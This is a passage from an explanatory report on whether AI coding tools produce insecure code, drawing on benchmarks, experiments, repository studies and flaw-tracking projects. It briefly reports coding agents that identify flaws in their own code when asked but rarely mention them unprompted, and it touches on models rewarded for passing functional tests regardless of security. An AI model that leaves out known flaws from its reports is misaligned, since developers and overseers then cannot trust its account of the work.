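|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2026 | Single functions | The analyser finds no known flaw | 68% |
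| BaxBench, in von Arx and colleagues | Small web applications | Works and survives attacks | 60% |
| SusVibes, in Endor Labs, April 2026 | Features in real projects | Works and passes security tests | 24.0% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, in Wu and colleagues | Missing parts of real projects | Works and survives attacks | 25.1% |

The last two scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. In SusVibes and most of the Last Secure Code Benchmark, each task comes from code in which somebody had already shipped a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, because they wanted a hard test. BaxBench uses small applications that are not based on past vulnerabilities.

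The same code can also look good or terrible depending on how its security is scored. A program fails an exploit test if any one of several attacks succeeds, so it can fail even when most of its security decisions are right. Amplifying's *AI Security Decisions* instead scored each security requirement separately, and found that two agents met about 84% of the most important ones in the applications they built. If a program had to meet ten such requirements and the failures were independent, it would meet all ten only 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17). Failures in real programs probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher.

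To estimate its costs, a firm needs to know how many flaws AI adds to an ordinary month's work. It can't calculate that from these scores without also knowing what share of its changes resemble the test tasks, which the benchmarks don't measure. Suppose the online shop makes 500 changes a month and its AI tool fails 44% of the time when a change offers an opportunity for a flaw. The tool would add 11 flawed changes a month if 5% of changes offer that opportunity, and 88 if 40% do.

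They do provide strong evidence for the narrower claim that when a task is easy to implement insecurely and nobody mentions the risk, current models often produce code that seems to work but is insecure.

### Whether newer models do better

The security of AI-written code has barely improved on Veracode's tests. The average score has stayed within a point or two of 55%, and the best score in 2026 is four points below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini reached in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025). That drop is weak evidence of decline, because it compares two different models on 80 tasks. The average also depends on which models Veracode includes. But if security were improving as quickly as general coding ability, the improvement should be visible even in these figures.

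The tests on working programs are more encouraging. When BaxBench appeared in early 2025, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Later that year, they succeeded against about a quarter of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. On SusVibes, the secure share rose from 11.8% for SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet to 24.0% for Cursor with GPT-5.5.

Part of that second rise has nothing to do with security, because a joint score goes up when more programs work, even if the working ones are no safer. About 21% of SWE-Agent's working solutions were secure, compared with about 28% of Cursor's. If the share had stayed at 21%, better functionality would still have lifted the joint score to nearly 18%. So roughly half of the improvement came from code working more often, and the rest from more of the working code being secure.

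Some of the improvement may also come from memorization. The SusVibes tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the published fix during training. Endor Labs leaves such tasks out of its scores and inspects the agent's edits for signs that it reproduced a known fix. This is sensible, but as a result, scores from different versions of the table may not cover the same tasks.

Newer models therefore seem to write somewhat safer code, at least as part of whole programs. But they have improved much more at writing code that works, and the strongest agents still fail to address most of the traps in the hardest tests.

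### Requests that leave security out

The most obvious cause is that people ask for features without stating the security requirements. The product manager who requested the shop's order page, for example, didn't specify how many codes a visitor may try before being locked out, or whether the page should show the customer's home address. An agent could therefore allow unlimited guesses and display everything, and still fulfill the request.

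The failures in the Last Secure Code Benchmark fit this explanation well. Agents did best on memory safety, where they produced working, secure code on 34.3% of tasks. Memory safety mostly means checking that data fits into the space set aside for it. A careful programmer includes such checks anyway, and the code itself shows where they are needed. The rate was 18.3% for access control. It was only 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places it should never contact, and 0.7% for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold. To prevent these last two kinds of flaw, the agent needs to know the owner's rules, which the specification didn't contain.

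In one failure that Wu and colleagues trace, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports archives, each containing settings in a text format called YAML. The specification required the code to parse every entry but left the method open. Kimi-K3 used the default loader, which attackers can abuse because it lets a YAML file specify what kind of Java object the program creates. Kimi-K3 also wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and expanded its tests from 27 checks to 33. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same loader and passed every test.

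Missing requirements explain only some of the failures. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by about one point. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently avoid many flaws that it had left in. But more than half of its solutions still failed, and none of the models improved much on information exposure or request forgery. Zhao and colleagues found that hints about the relevant types of flaw raised the secure share on SusVibes by only about three points.

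### Insecure patterns in the training data

Language models learn to code from existing programs, many of which are old and insecure. Veracode argues that a model reproduces whatever it has seen most often, such as SQL commands built by inserting user input directly into the command text. It suggests that Java does so badly because public repositories contain millions of lines of Java written before modern security practice.

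This explanation is plausible but incomplete. SQL injection is Veracode's own example of an insecure pattern that is common in training data, yet models avoid it in 83% of the tasks, much more often than we would expect if only the pattern's frequency mattered. Models also train on the many warnings programmers have written about SQL injection.

The hypothesis that old code explains Java's 30% at Veracode holds up better. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, results differ between languages largely because the tasks in each language contain different types of flaw. That can't explain Java's result at Veracode, which tests the same four flaws in every language. But Veracode hasn't shown that old code is the reason, and awkward security libraries, for example, could have the same effect.

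More direct evidence comes from an audit in which security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of the six models Wu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Fable 5 did so even more literally. The models had probably seen these public projects in training, so such copying may be rarer on a firm's private code. Because the experts examined only failed attempts, the audit doesn't show how often recalling code helped a model succeed.

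Model training may add to the problem. A model trained to pass functional tests gets no extra reward for writing the secure version of a function when the insecure one also passes. Veracode and Wu et al. both suggest this as a cause, but neither tested it.

### Invented package names

AI tools can also create a security risk through the packages they recommend. Most programs depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that developers download by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, because a plausible name is easy to generate. If a model repeatedly generates the same name, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. Anyone who then installs the recommended package installs the attacker's code.

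Suppose a model suggests that the shop's developer install a package named `order-code-lookup`, which nobody has ever published. The installation fails with an error message, and a coding agent would probably read it and try something else. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds without an error, so the agent's ability to run code and react to errors, which usually makes it more reliable, no longer helps.

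The main benchmarks barely measure this risk. Wu and colleagues, for instance, supplied the packages each project needed and cut off network access, so their agents could not download a malicious one.

### Copying from nearby code

An agent working on an existing project reads some of its code first, and usually should, because new code has to fit in with the old. But the old code may contain flaws. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the first experiments on whether coding agents copy these flaws. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

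In the first experiment, agents wrote web applications in a folder that already contained up to five others. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four frameworks. The new application didn't depend on its neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and also ran each task with no neighbours. They tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each task.

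Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the joint score by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The total gap of 7.8 points is modest, and notable mainly because the agents had no need to look at the other applications. Scores did not change consistently when the neighbours contained only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than simply getting careless around bad code.

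The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. In these languages, a program that doesn't check the size of its input may write past the end of its reserved memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control. Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known flaw of this kind and asked an agent to fill the gap. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks with the same gap and instructions within each pair, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Five agents attempted every task five times.

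The effect was much larger here, with the share of secure results averaging 35.4 percentage points lower when the neighbouring code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 points to 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%. In one OpenSC task, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file that did a similar job. It included a size check in its own code when that file had one, but not when the researchers had removed the check from the file.

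The experiments' results probably differ partly because the C and C++ agents had to study the surrounding code to do the job. The selection of flaws also contributed, because Sun and colleagues needed ones with similar code elsewhere in the same project. An automatic search found such code for 253 of 804 candidates, and the researchers chose their 20 after reviewing about 50 of these by hand. The 35.4 points therefore apply to a situation that is fairly common but far from universal.

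The C and C++ experiment also had no neutral version, because the agents couldn't have done the tasks without the surrounding code. It therefore can't show how much of the gap arose because insecure examples made the code less secure and how much because secure examples made it more secure. It tested whether the code worked only by compiling the project, a much weaker check than the web experiment's.

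Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, as many teams do, can make the copying worse. When Sun and colleagues gave that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap grew to 55 points. Warnings about copying bugs and general requests for security narrowed the gap for every agent but didn't close it.

After GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote vulnerable C and C++ solutions, Sun and colleagues asked each agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another, similarly vulnerable part of the project. A model's explanation of its own behavior isn't always reliable, but these answers are consistent with the experiment. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude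 Opus 5.5 did so in its final message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

The 69.9% comes only from code that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable, so it doesn't show that self-review is an easy fix. The researchers didn't measure how often an agent would report a flaw in secure code, and developers lose time on each false alarm.

Sun and colleagues worry that flaws could multiply as each copy becomes a model for the next. This remains a prediction, because they studied only a single step. The same process should also spread good practices in a project whose code is mostly secure. If they are right, the cost of using an agent depends partly on how secure the existing code is. In a firm with a large backlog of old flaws, the agent would repeat some of them in new code, which would add to the firm's costs and give it more reason to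 fix the old flaws first.

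## Whether AI-written code is less secure than human code

Every task in the SusVibes benchmark comes from a feature that people first shipped with a vulnerability, so the original programmers would score 0%, worse than the best agents. This doesn't show that agents are safer than people, because the benchmark excludes features that people wrote securely. But it does mean that a high failure rate for AI isn't enough on its own to show that security and compliance costs cancel the productivity gains.

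### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose the shop compares an agent's first drafts with pages that its senior developer wrote and a colleague reviewed, and finds twice as many flaws in the drafts. The agent may write worse code, but the missing review could also explain the whole difference, as could the developer's experience or a harder set of tasks. To isolate the effect of AI, the shop would have to keep the task, the project, the people's skill, the amount of review, and the tool that looks for flaws the same.

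*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) sets out rules for laboratory experiments that compare people with models. Under these rules, people and models get identical instructions, and their programs run in identical environments. Researchers compare students with basic models and senior developers with stronger ones. They first test whether each program works, then run the same automatic checks on all those that pass.

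Most earlier comparisons broke one of these rules. In one that Egli and Balebako discuss, some models had worked examples or extra training that the human programmers didn't get. In another, people and models received the same instructions, but a single programmer wrote all the human solutions. Egli and Balebako report that such studies disagree on whether people or models write more secure code.

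Their own pilot shows how hard it is to run a fair test. They planned to have five OpenAI models each write 60 programs for each of 13 Python exercises. Of these 3,900 planned programs, 2,615 ran and produced the right answer. The analyser found too few security issues to support any conclusion about whether people or models write safer code. The human solutions were also unusually good, since most came from top-ranked players in a programming contest. The few issues found clustered by exercise rather than by model, and people seemed to make the same mistakes as the models on the same exercises. If this is true more generally, a study's choice of tasks may affect its result more than who or what wrote the code.

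### Experiments with programmers

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which critics of AI coding tools often cite, compared programmers who solved security-related tasks with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In Perry's 2023 workshop version, participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts had fewer vulnerabilities. That may be because careful prompting helps, or because careful people write safer code anyway.

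Sandoval and Pearce (2023) got a different result in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the control group's. Sandoval and Pearce concluded that the assistant added little risk, at least for this task.

Both experiments were small and used early OpenAI code models, now long out of date. Perry and colleagues had 47 participants, a mix of students and professionals, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict. A linked list in C mainly tests whether the programmer keeps track of memory, while Perry and colleagues set several security tasks in three languages. In a later experiment, which Jost and colleagues also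 summarise, 25 participants wrote a sign-in function and a transaction function in C. Those with access to GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem, but access made no difference on the easier one.

Jost and colleagues ran their own, larger experiment with 159 freelance developers, each paid $60. They assigned 53 to the free version of Google's Gemini, 53 to the paid version and 53 to work without AI. Everybody built the same small web application in Python, with functions for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting links. The researchers told all three groups to pay attention to security. Two reviewers checked each working submission for five flaws and gave a point for each flaw the developer had avoided.

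| Share of working submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

(Cross-site request forgery means that a malicious website gets a logged-in visitor's browser to send the application a request the visitor never intended.)

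The differences in average score weren't statistically significant, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). This doesn't prove that the groups wrote equally secure code, but the estimates favour AI and make a large harm unlikely. After adjusting for experience and workload, Jost and colleagues estimate that free Gemini multiplied a developer's odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.31, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.93.

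The table also shows that developers working without AI left more than three of the five flaws in a typical application, even though they knew that security mattered. They still rated the security of their work at 5.23 out of 7. The Gemini groups rated theirs only slightly higher, at 5.41 and 5.48, so overconfidence was not limited to AI users. More experienced programmers wrote safer code, although the paper gives two different sizes for this effect.

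The experiment has some limitations. The researchers scored only working submissions, and the free Gemini group produced fewer of them (41) than the group without AI (47) or the paid Gemini group (50). The researchers also couldn't verify that everyone followed the rules about AI, although they excluded 30 people whose answers showed they had broken the rules. Gemini was a chat tool in this experiment, so the results may not apply when an agent writes the whole application.

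Gemini made no significant difference to completion time either, so there was no measurable productivity gain or security cost in this experiment.

### Comparing two versions of the same program

Researchers can study very large samples by having a model write its own version of existing human code instead of recruiting programmers. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects. They gave each function's written description to models from the OpenAI GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families, and ran the analyser Semgrep on all the versions.

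| Share of functions with a security finding | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Human code did better than all three models' code in Python and Java, by a wide margin in Java. In C, the shares were close, but human code had the most findings that Semgrep rates as severe. It had 13,565, compared with 5,941 for OpenAI's model, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Half of the findings in human C code were buffer overflows (writing past the end of reserved memory). The models produced fewer of these but, with some exceptions, more race conditions and command injections.

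About 62% of the findings behind DeepSeek's very poor result in Java were for logging sensitive information or leaving debugging code in place, which developers often do while building something and then clean up. But DeepSeek's Java code also had 10.9 times as many severe findings as the human code. OpenAI's had 7.3 times as many and Qwen's only 1.6 times, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the model, even among models of a similar age.

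It is unclear which side the comparison favours. The human authors knew their projects, and their functions had survived in a public code base, where others could correct them. The models had only a short description and no chance to run or revise their code. Egli and Balebako criticised an earlier version of the study on these grounds, arguing that the models had started with a different task from the humans. But the models' functions were only about half as long, partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases. Shorter functions have fewer places for a flaw, so the models' advantage in C may partly reflect missing features. Improta and colleagues also didn't require the functions to work. More than 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or malformed, and Semgrep can't find flaws in code that fails to parse.

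The models were also old by the time the study appeared. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and Semgrep reported security findings on about a third of them. But the tasks came from a set they had chosen because it was prone to problems, so the result can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, came closer to giving people and models the same job by using 851 programming competition problems, with the same problem statement for both. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote 7,223 C++ programs, which the researchers compared with 1,695 human solutions that the competitions had accepted. They checked the code for flaws with several methods, which gave conflicting results about whether the people or the models did better.

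When the researchers ran the programs with tools that detect memory errors and invalid arithmetic, 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones triggered an alarm. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, the odds of an alarm were still 2.15 times as high for AI code. However, the odds of a warning from a static analyser were lower for AI code after adjusting for its length. Model checking, which searches mathematically for an input that would break the program, also favoured AI code. The alarms are the best evidence because they record errors that occurred when the programs ran. Most of the static warnings concerned code quality, and the model checker produced a conclusive result for only 39.9% of programs. Some of those results relied on inputs that the competition's rules excluded.

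The AI disadvantage disappeared among programs that passed all their tests, where 1.8% of the AI programs (14 of 764) triggered an alarm, compared with 3.6% of the human ones (27 of 748). This is the relevant comparison for a firm that tests its code, but Mahmud and colleagues are right not to rely on it. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the AI programs that passed may have been the ones for easy problems.

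Today's frontier agents are much better at writing working code than the three models tested, so the overall gap between 9.3% and 2.6% may be weak evidence about them. Mahmud and colleagues limit their claim to those three models. Many of the errors they counted are also harmless in competition programs, which attackers have no reason to target. The study is most useful as a warning about measurement, since a researcher using only one of these methods could have confidently reported either answer, depending on the method.

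### Code in real projects

Public repositories contain the code that developers chose to keep, but nobody assigns the tasks, so people and agents may do different kinds of work.

The most worrying figures come from the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. They counted the new Semgrep findings that each saved change, or commit, added to a project:

| Who wrote the committed code | Findings added per 1,000 lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 lines |
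|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, more than 99% (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits added findings at about 3.8 times the human-only rate, while commits that people and agents wrote together were almost as clean as human-only ones. After subtracting the findings that each kind of commit fixed, the net figures were 0.08 for human-only code, 0.07 for joint work and 0.39 for vibe coding. If having an agent write code were enough to make it insecure, joint work should look noticeably worse than human-only code. The pattern fits better with the idea that people catch flaws when closely involved, but people may also choose vibe coding for projects where they care less about security.

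The 3.8 is also less reliable than it looks. Baumann and colleagues give no margin of error for it and don't adjust for project, programming language or type of file. A single Semgrep rule produced 33% of all findings. It warns when a project using GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically, refers to an outside component by a label that the component's owner could later attach to different code. This is a real risk, but it comes from configuration and has little to do with how well an agent writes application code such as a login page. The paper doesn't break down this rule's findings by who wrote the code, so readers can't tell how much of the gap the rule explains.

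Commit size is another problem. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that is an average over all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, even though vibe coding made up 41.1% of sessions. The other commits would then have been far larger on average. Some may have included generated files or copied libraries, which would lower the number of findings per line without making the code people wrote any safer.

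Even the human-only code came from sessions in which an agent helped with tasks such as debugging or explaining code. About 16% of the sessions came from the project of the company that makes the recording tool.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) did not find agents' code less secure than human code. The study covered 33,596 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and 4,027 by people, all from public projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. In the 8,933 pull requests that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest one of eight types of flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

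None of the eight types was significantly more common in the agents' code. Hardcoded credentials (passwords or access keys written directly into the code) appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Commands that run text as code, which are dangerous if an attacker can supply the text, appeared in 0.2% of agents' pull requests and 0.8% of human ones.

The average across agents mostly reflects Codex, which supplied about 59% of the agent pull requests in this analysis. Individual agents differed widely, with a suspicious pattern in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's typical pull request was nearly ten times the size of a human one (495 changed lines compared with 52), so it had many more chances to match a pattern. Per line, the differences between people and all five agents were negligible.

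Kraishan also followed merged pull requests for 90 days. By his measure, projects reversed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, while the other three agents were close to the human rate. The measure is rough because it relies on the wording of later commit messages and may include reversals of other changes to the same file. He also counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and found that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code.

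His data on review are less helpful here because they cover only agents. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each, and Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first one, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Without figures for human pull requests, we cannot tell whether reviewers checked the agents' code more closely than human code. If they did, some of the apparent safety of the agents' code would be due to the reviewers.

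The two repository studies probably disagree largely because their detection tools differed. Kraishan's search covered only eight types of flaw in three programming languages, and it would have missed the configuration problem behind a third of Baumann and colleagues' findings.

The amount of checking probably differed too. Kraishan chose popular projects, where an agent's pull request usually needs a maintainer's approval. Many of the developers in Baumann and colleagues' sample may have been working on their own projects, with nobody else to object to the code. The technology was also very different, since Kraishan's data end in July 2025 and Baumann and colleagues' come from 2026. Some of Kraishan's human contributors may also have used AI without disclosing it, which would make the human and agent contributors look more alike.

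### More changes can mean more flaws

The evidence doesn't support the general claim that AI-written code has more security flaws per change than the code it replaces. The best recent experiment with programmers slightly favors AI-written code, and the repository studies conflict. The evidence is stronger for two narrower claims. Unrevised code from older models was often less secure than human code, especially in Java, and code that an agent writes almost entirely by itself may well be less secure when nobody checks it closely.

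But the offset argument doesn't need AI to write worse code than people. Suppose a firm makes 100 changes a month and 2% of them contain a security flaw. It then adopts AI, doubles its output and gets safer changes as well:

| | Changes per month | Changes with a flaw | Flaws per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| With AI, safer changes | 200 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| With AI, equally safe changes | 200 | 2% | 4 |
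| With AI, changes twice as likely to have a flaw | 200 | 4% | 8 |

In the second row, each change is 40% less likely to contain a flaw, yet the firm ships 20% more flaws. To stay at two a month, it would have to cut the rate to 1%. In general:

> flaws with AI ÷ flaws without AI = (changes with AI ÷ changes without AI) × (flaw rate with AI ÷ flaw rate without AI)

For the safer changes, this gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The premise therefore holds only for total flaws. A firm that uses AI to ship more changes will also ship more flaws unless its flaw rate falls at least as fast as its output grows. Baumann and colleagues similarly warn that the growth of vibe coding could increase the absolute number of new security problems.

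This version of the premise is easier to defend, but it supports the critics' case less. With 100 extra changes, the firm gets 0.4 extra flaws if AI-written changes are safer, and six if they are twice as likely to contain a flaw. The cost of repairs could therefore differ by a factor of 15, and the studies don't establish which case is closer to the truth for an ordinary firm.

The result also depends on what the firm would have done without AI. If it would have stayed at 100 changes, AI adds 0.4 flaws a month in the safer case. If it would have doubled its output by hiring developers as careful as its existing staff, it would have shipped four flaws a month, so AI prevents 1.6.

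All of these sums give every flaw the same weight. In the C code Improta and colleagues studied, OpenAI's model wrote slightly more functions with a finding than humans did, but its code had fewer than half as many severe findings. A firm could therefore ship more flaws and face less danger, and shipping fewer would not rule out a disaster from one of them.

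## What happens when the flaws reach users

Most flaws in released software never hurt anybody. The SQL injection flaw in the shop's order page is exploitable only if an attacker can reach the page and gain something by attacking it, which wasn't true of the mock-up on the laptop. It becomes an exploited flaw once an attack succeeds. A loss follows if the attack costs somebody something, such as days without sales or money that thieves take with stolen card details. To compare that risk with saved working time, a firm can use the expected loss:

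> **Expected loss** = probability that attackers exploit the flaw × cost if they do

If the order page has a 2% chance of a successful attack in a year, and an attack would cost the shop $300,000, the shop's expected loss is $6,000 a year. On average, 49 out of 50 similar shops lose nothing in a given year and one loses $300,000, so a firm that has not yet had an incident has learned little about how safe its code is.

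Flaws vary greatly in how likely they are to be exploited. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of flaws that researchers have traced to AI tools, includes one that let a stranger become the administrator of a program called MyTube. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, can be exploited only by an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone, somewhere, will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied 469 GitHub security advisories (public notices about a flaw) that cited a commit with signs of AI use, usually the one that fixed the flaw. More than half had a severity rating of high or critical, but the median EPSS score was 0.35%, and only two of the 369 advisories with a score exceeded 10%. Other advisories from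 the same months had almost the same severity ratings and EPSS scores. Attackers evidently ignore most flaws, including many severe ones. But a flaw in the shop's private website has no EPSS score, so the owner has to guess the chance that someone will exploit it.

### Tracing published flaws to AI tools

The Vibe Security Radar, which a security lab at Georgia Tech started in May 2025, tracks security flaws caused by AI-written code. It collects public advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, to find the commit that the faulty lines came from. According to the project's description of its method, it checks that commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a note naming the tool as co-author or the tool's email address. Finally, the lab uses a language model to assess, from the fix and the suspect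 commit, whether the AI-written change caused the flaw or only touched the same file.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the Radar found about 18 such flaws in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March. The latest available count, from March 24, is 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

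The true number is almost certainly higher. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that the Radar had scanned by then came with a fix, and it can't trace a flaw without one. The count also leaves out closed-source products. Completion tools leave no mark in the code's history, and some developers delete the marks that agents leave.

Marks also disappear when a project squashes a pull request, combining its commits into one. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) checked their search of commits against a separate list of 84,704 projects that had received pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, and found that the search had detected Codex in only 37 of them. The Radar tries to get around this by looking up the original pull request, but its results still overrepresent tools that sign their work. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to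 The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Claude Code is widely used and always leaves a signature, so its share of the cases doesn't show that its code is worse than Codex's.

The project's code page calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which is slightly too strong because the Radar can also wrongly attribute flaws to AI. The same page gives its first screening step a precision of about 80%, though a more thorough check follows. Marks of AI authorship can also mislead. Segal and colleagues discarded 29 of their original 498 advisories because the supposed AI agent Devin was a human contributor of that name. Still, the Radar probably misses far more cases than it wrongly attributes to AI.

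Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, estimates that the real total is five to ten times as high, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that seems to have relied heavily on vibe coding. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories, but the Radar could confirm AI's role in only about 20. If AI caused nearly all 300, OpenClaw alone would account for between two fifths and three quarters of the estimated total. The multiplier is an educated guess from unusual projects and could be much too high or much too low.

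### Why the count is not a rate

The Radar's 74 cases on March 20 were about 0.17% of the 43,849 advisories they came from. Zhao told The Register that this is not AI's share of all flaws, because the other advisories include AI-written code that the Radar couldn't recognise. He pointed out that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so treating the 74 as a full count would make AI-written code look implausibly safe.

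He is right about the ratio, but missing marks explain less of the gap than he suggests. The 4% presumably also depends on Claude Code's signature, so deleting a signature would remove the commit from both figures. The age of the code probably matters more, since many of the flaws researchers report today are in code written years before coding agents existed. Many AI-written commits also go into small projects that nobody searches for vulnerabilities. Because the two figures cover such different code, the count can't show whether AI-written code is safer or more dangerous.

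The growth is also hard to interpret. The monthly count rose almost sixfold from January to March. Khosravani and Mockus found that among projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, AI's share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. According to Segal and colleagues, GitHub's reviewed database added at most 422 advisories a month in 2025, but at least 1,366 a month from March. A fourfold rise in AI's share and a threefold rise in advisories could together explain the whole increase without AI-written code getting any worse, although the periods don't match exactly and flaws surface some time after the code is written.

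Advisories have risen partly because people are looking harder for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. A single project can also shift the figures. OpenClaw accounted for five of the ten newest entries on the Radar in late March, and Securelist's *Vulnerability reports* counts more than 200 CVEs for it in the second quarter.

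Zhao also sees people moving from accepting suggestions line by line to releasing whole projects they have barely read. This shift may well make software more dangerous, but it would raise the Radar's count even if it didn't, because agents often sign their commits and completion tools don't. Signed AI work is becoming more common in repairs too. Segal and colleagues found AI marks on commits cited by 1.0% of advisories in 2025 and by 6.4% to 9.9% in the months from July to September 2026.

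Later counts would be even harder to compare with these. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI (2026) found that by June, notable organisations were publishing about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs a month, more than three times the record before the announcement.

Khosravani and Mockus come closer to measuring a rate, though for bugs in general, not just security flaws. They looked at bug fixes made by people and checked whether an AI tool had made the previous commit to the same file. If AI commits were as likely as others to cause bugs, their share of these previous commits would match their share of all the project's commits. Claude Code's share was only 0.33 times as large as expected, OpenHands' 0.38 times and Aider's 0.56 times.

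This is evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally buggier, but the measure counts only fixes made by people, so it misses every case where a developer has the agent fix its own mistake. Such cases may be common, since 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. There has also been less time to find bugs in recent code.

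### Leaks from AI-built apps

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a clear case of AI-written code. Its founder said that AI had written all of it, according to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026). The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's misconfigured database let anyone read and change its contents. It exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and many private messages between agents. Anyone who found the database could have posted as any agent on the site.

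The founder's statement establishes that AI wrote the code, but not that AI caused the leak. He could have chosen the database settings himself, and a hurried human programmer might have made the same mistake. The cost of the leak is also hard to estimate. A leaked email address usually costs its owner little, while a stolen token could cost a lot if someone used it before the site fixed the flaw.

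Apps built with Lovable, a service that turns descriptions into working apps, leaked more sensitive data. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that researchers examined 159,041 of these apps and found about 4,000 that gave private data to outsiders, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. A passport takes much longer to replace than a password, and a scan of the old one may still be useful to a fraudster.

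About 2.5% of the apps leaked. Unlike the Radar's count, this is a rate, and it is probably higher among apps with something to leak, since many of the apps probably held nothing private. AI is also known to have helped build these apps, but blaming it for the leaks remains an inference without a similar survey of apps that people built by hand.

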